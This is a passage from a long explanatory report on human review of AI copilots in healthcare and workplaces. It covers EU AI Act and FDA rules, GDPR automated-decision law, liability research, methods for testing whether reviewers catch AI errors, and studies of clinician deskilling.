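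Paragraph 1 requires *effective* oversight, so adding a warning and a stop button may not be enough, even if a provider claims that they satisfy paragraph 4. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how an authority could check whether oversight is effective. A checklist takes few resources, but an authority using one could approve oversight that doesn't work. An experiment with real users provides better evidence, but it takes more resources and its result may not hold in another hospital or after the next update.

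### What hospitals and employers must do

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must give the job of oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works
- stop using it, and tell the provider and the authorities, if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk
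- keep its automatic logs for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace.

If the system helps to make decisions about people in areas such as hiring or credit, the deployer must tell those people too.

The most useful words in Article 26 are "authority" and "support". A junior doctor lacks authority if they need a consultant's permission to override the AI, and a reviewer with 12 seconds per scan arguably lacks support, although the article sets no minimum time.

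A separate duty on AI literacy applies to all AI systems, including ordinary office copilots. Organisations once had to try to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty. Organisations must now take measures to help staff learn about AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

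### Which copilots are high-risk?

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for. The product route covers products regulated under the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, including medical devices. According to MDCG (2025), guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, medical AI is high-risk under this route if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if it also needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally needs this assessment under current device rules, so AI that reads mammograms is high-risk.

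The second route covers the uses listed in Annex III, which span eight areas, including education, employment and essential services. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan.

| Copilot | High-risk? | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Marks suspicious areas on mammograms | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Suggests diagnoses to doctors | Normally yes | 2 August 2028 |
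| Only drafts notes of a visit | Probably not | – |
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Scores people applying for loans | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Drafts emails, slides and reports | Not in ordinary use | – |

A scribe that only records and summarises may not be a medical device, or may belong to the lowest class, which manufacturers can generally certify themselves. A tool that drafts replies to patients is harder to classify. If its maker intends it to suggest treatment, it is much more likely to count as a medical device than if it only tidies up the doctor's wording.

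ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* describes four exceptions for Annex III uses, including narrow procedural tasks, preparatory work and improving the result of work a person has already completed. An AI that edits a manager's finished appraisal may therefore be exempt from duties that would apply if it wrote the first draft. However, a system that profiles people is always high-risk.

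Office software can also become high-risk through its marketing. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose assistant as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

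An employer can take on the provider's duties by accident. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that this can happen when a company uses a general chatbot for a high-risk purpose, or builds an agent on one to sift CVs or manage performance. The company would then have to assess the system's risks and write its technical documentation, as well as oversee its use.

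### Why the duties start later

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until then, hospitals and employers have no duties under Articles 14 and 26, though other laws already apply to them.

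If a company puts a product model on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private clinic could therefore keep using old mammography software that doesn't meet Article 14, although AI makers update their products so often that few may stay unchanged for long.

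The oversight duties for medical AI could also become narrower. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14 on human oversight, because other product laws protect people equally well. These limits must not reduce overall protection. In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) also proposed revising the medical device rules in a way that would amend Annex I. The Omnibus itself moved only machinery to the part of Annex I where Article 14 does not apply directly.

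### The American exemption for software a doctor can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) calls "non-device" software. To qualify, software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or certain signals and patterns.
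2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the first condition excludes image analysis. AI that marks a mammogram is a device even if it explains every mark perfectly and a radiologist checks each one. The exclusion makes some sense, because a doctor can compare a drug recommendation with a published guideline, but an image contains no comparable list of reasons. The same chatbot could therefore be exempt when it suggests a diagnosis from written notes and a device when it also reads the scan.

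Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the statute's fourth condition, which requires software to have "the purpose of enabling" independent review. The maker doesn't have to show that doctors actually carry out the review. Many people in the chatbot experiment never opened a source link. If doctors behave similarly, software could qualify because they can check its advice, and that advice could reach patients without either a regulator or an attentive reviewer having examined it.

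### What the 2026 guidance changed

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its interpretation of the four conditions, replacing its 2022 guidance. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had called that guidance too restrictive. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did not seek public comment before making the change, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

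Lawyers' accounts of how the FDA's guidance treats automation bias seem to conflict. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* says the FDA removed a discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* says the guidance warns that automation bias can make clinicians rely too much on software, especially when time is short. It also says that software for time-critical decisions remains a medical device.

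Both can be right, because they concern different conditions. The deleted passage was about the third condition, whether software merely "supports" a professional, while the warning is about the fourth, independent review. Faegre Drinker (2026) also finds more emphasis on independent review as a way to reduce automation bias. So automation bias still matters under the guidance, but mainly as a reason to show doctors where a recommendation came from.

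National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the FDA will also ease enforcement for some software that gives one recommendation instead of several. JD Supra adds that this applies where only one option is clinically appropriate. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's ranked lists misled radiologists more often than its single diagnoses did, even though a list leaves the doctor a choice. The experiment included scans, so it doesn't match the exempt software exactly, but it gives little reason to think that the old preference for lists protected patients.

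### When does a signature count under the GDPR?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies to AI in hospitals and offices. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Exceptions apply to decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on health data.

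Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 simply by having an employee sign every decision. Human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, which requires a reviewer who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. If employees routinely apply the computer's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated.

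Suppose a bank's AI recommends refusing a loan. An employee's involvement is probably meaningful if they read the application, check the AI's reasoning for errors such as a repaid debt counted twice, and have the power to approve the loan, even if they end up agreeing with the refusal. It isn't meaningful if they see only the word "refuse" and a button, or need a manager's permission to disagree.

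Courts have also examined what human reviewers actually did. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated scores, and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that producing a score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A company that sells recommendations therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to its customer.

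This could matter for mammograms that no person reads. If an AI clears a woman until the next screening round, that looks like a solely automated decision with a significant effect on her health, so the programme would probably need a specific law or her explicit consent. Article 22 does not apply if a radiologist looks at the image and is free to recall her. It is less clear whether it applies if the radiologist spends a few seconds on each image and almost never disagrees with the AI.

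The Commission has proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR, but the GDPR proposals were still under negotiation in summer 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* treats them as separate from the law passed that July. The UK has already rewritten its version of Article 22, which applies to decisions with "no meaningful human involvement".

### Mock jurors and the radiologist who disagreed

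In a malpractice case, the patient must usually show that the doctor breached a duty of care and that the breach caused harm. Courts have decided few such cases involving AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors.

A 2026 experiment gave 282 participants an account of a radiologist who missed an abnormality that an AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it twice, before and after seeing the AI's result.

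| How the radiologist read the scan | Participants who found a breach of duty |
|---|---|
| Once, after the AI's flag | About 75% |
| Before and after the AI's flag | 53% |

If about half of the participants read each version, the true difference probably lies between 11 and 33 percentage points. In both versions the radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm, so participants seem to have given credit for visible effort. Making people answer before they see the AI has not reliably improved accuracy in experiments, though reading twice may well be more careful. A hospital that adopts the second procedure could therefore spend more time on each scan and gain more legal protection than safety.

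The percentages are a poor guide to real verdicts because mock jurors read a short summary, without hearing expert witnesses or a lawyer's explanation of how often the AI raises false alarms. Comparing the two versions is more informative than looking at either percentage alone.

Other experiments also suggest that disagreeing with an AI is legally risky. Bernstein and colleagues found in 2025 that mock jurors were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had found what the radiologist missed than if the AI had missed it too. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Doctors who accepted an AI's recommendation of standard care faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it.

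### How blame can encourage deference

A doctor who wrongly overrides an AI leaves a record showing that the software was right. If the doctor wrongly follows an AI's flag, the result may be an unnecessary scan or biopsy, which is less likely to end in court. A doctor who rightly overrides a false flag gets no credit, because nothing happens.

Suppose an AI marks one spot on each of 1,000 women's scans, and a radiologist examines the marks closely and judges that each has a 0.5% chance of being cancer. If these estimates are right, dismissing all the marks means missing 5 cancers, and in each case a lawyer could show the jury the AI's mark. Recalling all 1,000 women removes that risk but produces 995 false alarms, or 199 for every cancer found. A screening programme might consider this far too many, but recalling everyone would be the safer choice for a radiologist who worried only about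 being sued.

Fear of blame tends to raise a and lower c in the break-even condition. It does the most damage when the doctor has information the AI lacks, which is when an override is most valuable.

Liability puts less pressure on radiologists when the AI doesn't mark a cancer. There is no flag to show a jury, and a radiologist who misses the cancer can point out that the software missed it too. Liability may make radiologists more cautious about dismissing marks without giving them much more reason to search the rest of the image, where the Nottingham readers lost the most sensitivity.

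These experiments measured what jurors think, so they don't show whether fear of liability changes doctors' decisions. To find that out, researchers would have to compare doctors who use the same AI but face different legal risks.

### Blame for the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex system fails, people tend to blame the person closest to the failure, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

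One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misread the situation and made it worse. Much of the early blame fell on them, although their information was misleading.

A radiologist can be in a similar position. The software company chooses the model, the hospital sets the threshold and the number of scans per hour, and the radiologist signs the report. If the AI misses a cancer and the radiologist overlooks it after a 16-second reading, the signature makes the radiologist look responsible, even though a slower schedule might have prevented the mistake.

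The New York lawyers whom a judge fined for citing decisions invented by AI could have checked them in minutes. It was fair to blame them because they had the means, the time and a clear duty to check. Elish's argument about scapegoats is stronger when a reviewer has fewer means, less time or a less clear duty to check.

Hospitals and software makers can also be held partly responsible. A hospital that breached Article 26 by assigning oversight to untrained staff would itself be at fault. A new EU product liability directive treats software as a product, so a patient injured by software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 may be able to claim compensation from its maker. But proving that the software was defective may be harder than pointing to the doctor's name on a report.

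### Does an oversight rule make a bad tool look safe?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms that governments use. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may override the algorithm, and some require the official's involvement to be meaningful.

Green's first objection is that these policies depend on abilities people mostly don't have. In the research he reviews, people often fail to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and explanations don't reliably help them. His second objection, which follows from the first, is that policies that rely on people to catch errors let an agency adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and answer every criticism by saying that a human makes the final decision. The policies make the tool look acceptable without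 making it safer, and let the agency and the vendor shift responsibility to front-line staff.

A speaker quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes, before putting it into use. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Under this approach, having a radiologist check every scan would count as a safeguard only if tests had shown that radiologists catch enough of that AI's errors. Article 14 requires effective oversight, but it doesn't clearly require the provider to run such a test.

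The evidence on clinical and office copilots supports much, but not all, of Green's first objection. MASAI and the trial of traffic-light ratings suggest that oversight can work in particular settings, which is a reason to test it in each setting before relying on it.

### What a named reviewer is still good for

Defenders of human review can accept much of this and still want a person to sign. A patient whose cancer went unnoticed can ask a named radiologist what happened, complain to a professional regulator or sue. Someone refused a loan can explain that the debt on their file belongs to another person with the same name, and an employee with the power to change the decision can correct it. If nobody is responsible for an individual case, the hospital may blame the software company, and the company may say the hospital misused its product.

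This defence doesn't depend on the reviewer being more accurate than the AI. A right of appeal can be valuable even if most appeals fail, because it lets people add missing facts and learn the reasons for a decision. The person who hears the appeal also has an advantage over someone who approves hundreds of suggestions a day, because they look at one disputed case and have a specific reason to think it may be wrong.

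Accountability requires control, so a hospital that wants its radiologists to answer for their reports has to give them enough time to read the scans and the freedom to disagree with the software. Otherwise the patient can complain to a named radiologist, but that radiologist could have done little to prevent the mistake. The organisation also needs separate internal checks to show that errors are being caught, because having someone to blame doesn't show this.

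## How can an organisation tell whether its human review works?

A signature on every report shows that someone approved it. To find out whether reviewers catch the AI's errors, an organisation has to test them on errors it already knows about. A workable plan has five steps:

1. State which errors the reviewer is there to catch.
2. Test the reviewers and the AI together before launch.
3. Give reviewers as much time as the test showed they need.
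4. Monitor the AI, the reviewers and the finished work.
5. Decide in advance what would make the organisation withdraw the tool.

Experiments support parts of this plan, but the plan as a whole is a matter of judgement.

### What is the reviewer there to catch?

The instruction "check the AI's output" is too vague to test, so an organisation should list the errors reviewers are meant to catch. A clinic that uses AI to draft replies to patients might list wrong doses, outdated advice and missed emergencies, and leave tone and length to the doctor. The list should rank errors by harm, so that a missed emergency counts for more than an outdated leaflet.

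Writing the list can also expose errors that no reviewer could catch. If a patient's record leaves out a drug allergy, a doctor who compares the draft with the record will find nothing wrong. The clinic needs another safeguard, such as asking the patient about allergies.

The list should cover the reviewer's whole job, which is often broader than the AI's task. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that evaluations often fail to show when AI is useful to clinicians because they measure trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. For example, an AI might predict which patients will get worse, but the doctor has to decide how to treat them, and could choose the wrong treatment even after agreeing with every correct prediction.

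### Testing the person and the AI together

Hospitals often test an AI on its own, but its accuracy alone doesn't show what happens when a doctor uses it. Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston want evaluations to cover the complete diagnostic system, AuntMinnie reports. *Augmentation or erosion?* also recommends measuring clinicians' performance directly, with and without AI.

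An organisation can test its human review by giving reviewers cases with known answers, some with the AI and some without. Half of the reviewers should start with the AI and half without it, which avoids the main weakness of the Nottingham study. The test also needs plenty of AI errors, as the Nottingham set had, or the organisation will learn little about how reviewers handle them.

A test with so many errors can make review look more useful than it is. Suppose reviewers keep 97% of the AI's right answers and correct 45% of its wrong ones:

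| | Test set, AI right 70% of the time | Daily work, AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| AI with reviewer | 81.4% | 94.4% |

The same reviewers add 11 points in the test but make the results slightly worse in daily work. The organisation should therefore apply the two rates from the test to the AI's real accuracy instead of relying on the overall score. Even then, reviewers may be less alert when errors are rare.

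### Matching oversight to who performs better

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu propose matching the oversight of an AI to the relative performance of the clinician and the AI. The break-even condition supports the idea, since a much weaker reviewer will usually do harm by overriding the AI. An organisation could apply the proposal like this:

| Result of the test | Possible arrangement |
|---|---|
| Clinicians are clearly better | The clinician decides, and the AI prompts a second look |
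| Both are about equally good but make different errors | Each judges separately, and another person settles disagreements |
| The AI is clearly better | The clinician checks facts, adds missing information and overrides only for a specific reason |

Whether the AI or the clinicians perform better can vary with the kind of case. An AI might outperform doctors on adults but not on children, so a hospital that relied on a single average could choose the wrong arrangement for children. The comparison can also change over time, as the AI improves or the clinicians lose practice.

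*Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises an article by Rodman and Zwaan, who suggest asking whether a clinician with AI reasons better than a clinician alone. That is a fair test of whether to introduce the AI, but it doesn't show whether the clinician's review makes the results more accurate.

### How much time does a review need?

The test before launch should record how long reviewers take when they catch enough errors. Suppose a clinic handles 80 replies a day and a careful review of each draft takes 90 seconds, or two hours in all. If writing each reply from scratch took two and a half minutes, or 200 minutes in all, the drafts would save 80 minutes a day.

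A manager who expected larger savings might set aside only 40 minutes for review, or 30 seconds per review. The clinic would then appear to save 160 minutes, but half of that would come from the shorter reviews. The catch rate from the test would no longer apply, because reviewers there had three times as long.

### What routine figures can hide

The override rate is as easy to log as the acceptance rate, and just as ambiguous. In these invented figures, an excellent AI and an inattentive reviewer produce the same low rate:

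| Per 1,000 suggestions | Excellent AI, careful reviewer | Poorer AI, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 12 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Right answers the reviewer overrides | 5 | 5 |
| Override rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Errors that get through | 2 | 90 |

Setting a target for overrides would not help, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting good suggestions.

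Other routine measures have similar problems:

| What the organisation sees | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers edit many drafts | They are correcting errors | They are changing the style and leaving the errors |
| Reviews get faster | Reviewers have become more skilled | They have started to skim |
| Reviewers agree with one another | They are all right | They all accept the same wrong suggestion |
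| Few errors come to light later | Few errors got through | Nobody has looked for them |

Counting errors found later comes closest to measuring what matters, but these errors can be slow to appear and too few to reveal a change. At the MASAI rate of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, a programme that screens 10,000 women a year would expect about 16. That number could easily vary from 8 to 24 by chance, so a 20% increase, to about 19, would go unnoticed.

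These figures are more useful as warnings. If review times halve in the month after a software update, the organisation should have someone check a random sample of approved work against the original evidence. Pesapane also recommends that radiologists write a one-line note whenever they overrule the AI or defer to it over their own judgement. After a year, these notes can show where the tool tends to fail in that department, but not the errors that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

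### Planting errors on purpose

A seeded error is a known mistake that an organisation plants in AI output to test whether reviewers catch it. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time, someone would have to check about 1,500 outputs thoroughly to find 30 natural errors. The organisation can plant 30 errors immediately, and it already knows the right answers. Airports test security staff in the same way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

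The planted errors should come from the list in the first step and resemble mistakes the AI has made. Some should be omissions, such as a reply that leaves out a warning, because primary care physicians missed dangerous omissions in drafted replies about as often as false statements. The test should also include outputs without errors, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

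The safest place for a test is a separate queue of old cases or invented patients, with no way to send anything. However, reviewers will know that it is a test and may check more carefully than usual. Errors in the normal queue give a more realistic result but carry more risk, so the organisation would need strict safeguards:

- Plant errors only in the files of invented patients or clients, so that nobody acts on a false statement about a real one.
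- Make the software block the item from leaving the system or entering a real record, even if the reviewer approves it.
- Tell the reviewer about the test as soon as they decide, before they telephone a pharmacy or order a scan.
- Give one person a list of all the planted errors and have them confirm at the end of each day that none remains.
- Stop the audit at once if any of these safeguards fails.

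Staff should know that the organisation runs these audits, but not which items are tests. Managers should use the results to improve the workload and the software before blaming individuals. Seeing the results immediately also lets reviewers learn whether their decisions were right, which many rarely find out.

Hospitals can test their reviewers on old scans from patients whose diagnosis is now certain, including some with cancers that the AI missed. Hiding the AI's marks on a current patient's mammogram would be unacceptable, because the test could cause a reviewer to miss a cancer.

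### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose reviewers catch 20 of 30 planted errors, or 67%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 81%, so the true catch rate could be a half or four-fifths. This interval comes from Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed catch rate (not the AI's accuracy, as in the break-even condition), n is the number of errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.667 and n = 30, the result is 0.648 ± 0.160. More errors give a narrower interval:

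| Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 20 of 30 | 67% | 49% to 81% |
| 67 of 100 | 67% | 57% to 75% |
| 200 of 300 | 67% | 61% to 72% |

If the reviewers caught 25 of 30 at the next audit, the improvement could still be due to chance. Even reviewers who caught all 30 might be missing as many as one error in nine, by the same formula.

Reviewers can also have a serious weakness that the average doesn't show. Suppose that 15 of the 30 errors were false statements and 15 were omissions, and that the reviewers caught 14 of the false statements but only 6 of the omissions. The total caught is still 20, but the interval for the catch rate is 70% to 99% for false statements and 20% to 64% for omissions. Here, 30 errors are enough to show that the reviewers need help with omissions.

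The formula assumes 30 independent results. If ten reviewers all see the same three errors, the organisation has 30 results but has learned little about how they would handle a fourth error. Three errors per person are also far too few to rank the reviewers.

### Checking again after an update

An AI's accuracy can change after launch, which engineers call drift. This can happen when the maker updates the software, a hospital buys a new scanner or different patients arrive. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* describes an analysis of 28,278 mammograms that considered factors such as the type of machine, the X-ray exposure and how firmly the machine compressed the breast.

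In an editorial on the Nottingham study, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warned that even experienced radiologists might overlook such changes once they are used to an AI that performs well. Hall reports that she proposed that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

Running the same images through the old and new versions makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a hospital keeps images of 100 known cancers, and the new version finds 3 that the old one missed but misses 13 that the old one found. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the hospital would have good reason to delay the update.

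However, the hospital can't use old images to find a problem with a new scanner, because the old scanner produced them. It has to add recent cases, but it may take a year or two to learn which of the women it cleared had cancer. It can spot some problems sooner by watching for sudden changes in the share of scans that the AI marks.

Clauser's test covers the AI, but an update can also affect the reviewers. If a new version makes different mistakes, people may keep looking for the old ones. The organisation could check whether they have adjusted by seeding a few errors that resemble the new version's mistakes.

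### What do professional bodies recommend?

In May 2026, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) issued joint guidance for radiology departments, the *ACR SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*. It covers how to govern and choose AI, test it locally before use and monitor it in practice. ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* also advises departments to keep an inventory of their AI tools, including the version of each.

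Departments that follow these steps can apply for recognition from the ACR. AHRA's *ARCH-AI Assess-AI Helping Hospital Administrators Advance Responsible AI in Medical Imaging* lists six main criteria, including sending data to a registry that lets departments compare their results. None of the six explicitly requires a test of whether radiologists catch the AI's errors. According to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*, a formal accreditation programme may follow, with approval expected in spring 2027.

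The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published the main American guidance for hospitals in general in September 2025. Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* describes it as non-binding advice in seven areas. The Joint Commission launched a certification in 2026, but Hooper Lundy & Bookman, a law firm, points out that it assesses how an organisation governs AI, not whether a particular product or use is appropriate. A certified hospital could still have reviewers who miss most errors.

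The advice to test and monitor AI locally has the best evidence behind it. For example, scores shifted when researchers installed Google's mammography system at British sites. Hospitals also need an inventory of the versions they use, because they can't retest a tool after an update they don't know about. Committees may help too, but there is little evidence that they make reviewers more accurate.

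The evidence for training is mixed. The Joint Commission and CHAI say continuing education can prevent misuse, but planted errors still misled the trained physicians in Pakistan. A hospital should test its staff after training instead of assuming the course worked.

### Did AI weaken doctors' skills in Poland?

Reviewers need to be able to do the work themselves, or they may not recognise a mistake. Deskilling is the loss of a person's unaided ability through reliance on a tool. The best-known evidence for it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

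Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies without AI in the three months before and after its introduction:

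| | Colonoscopies | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

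The last row of the table shows that, even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than they had before it arrived. The AI may not have fully made up for their loss of skill, or something else may have lowered detection throughout the second period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched more quickly, but the researchers had no record of how long each search took.

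The second period also had more men, which should have raised detection, and slightly younger patients, which should have lowered it. Detection was still lower in the second period after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remained. She also notes that detection was low from the start, so the results may not apply to American doctors, whose target is 35%.

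*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that two other measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is only partly convincing, because the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is a 20% drop, almost the same proportion as in the main measure, and it may have missed statistical significance only because the number varies more from patient to patient. But the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same, at about 0.06 per colonoscopy.

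### What happened when the AI was gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

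| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The Norwegian doctors' detection did not differ significantly between the periods before and after they used AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that these doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The fall in detection among the Polish doctors may therefore have been a temporary lapse that disappears once doctors no longer expect help.

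This is reassuring, but it does not rule out deskilling. The AI did not improve the experienced doctors' detection, so they may never have relied on it. The odds ratio for their finding a polyp after AI, compared with before, has a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall in detection from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that a Japanese hospital with AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms also saw no decline in detection without AI over three years, and that the better doctors kept improving. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some harm from the AI. The patients may also have differed, since doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the lead researcher, Okumura, attributes this gap mainly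 to unmeasured differences between the groups and agrees that readers should interpret the study cautiously.

### Do people still learn the work?

A newcomer who uses AI from the start may never develop the skill to check it. Radiologists call this "never-skilling" (Wu, 2026, *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*).

In a trial by Shen and Tamkin at Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that those with AI scored 50% on average on a quiz afterwards, while the others scored 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer of AI code needs most. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the AI group did not finish the task significantly faster.

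The same overview describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with the opposite result. Access to an assistant raised the unaided test scores of their 211 participants by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked the AI to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access. The engineers who learned more in Shen and Tamkin's trial had also used the AI to understand the work, not just to do it. However, participants in both experiments chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have learned more because they were more motivated.

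*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading. After 10 to 15 minutes with AI, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), by contrast, earlier AI use did not harm unaided performance, and less educated participants did slightly better. However, the follow-up questions were about the task participants had just done with AI, so they did not test whether people could do a new one.

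Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours, so they say little about a professional who uses AI for years. They do show that good work with AI is weak evidence of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Their results with AI had made them look better than they were. (Weaker solvers may also have been more likely to ask for help.)

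### Does unaided practice help?

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". If AI caused the fall in detection among the Polish doctors, the obvious remedy of working regularly without it did not prevent that fall. They still did almost half of their colonoscopies unaided after AI was introduced.

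Unaided practice can also be worse for patients. The less experienced doctors in Norway found polyps in about 8 more patients per 100 with AI, so some patients would lose that benefit on days without it. Wu suggests that trainees interpret each image themselves before they see the AI's assessment. The patient still benefits from the AI, the trainee can compare the two answers, and the hospital gets a record of the trainee's unaided accuracy. This works for a scan but not for a colonoscopy, which a doctor can't easily repeat. Doctors can also practise safely on old cases with known answers, which provide immediate feedback.

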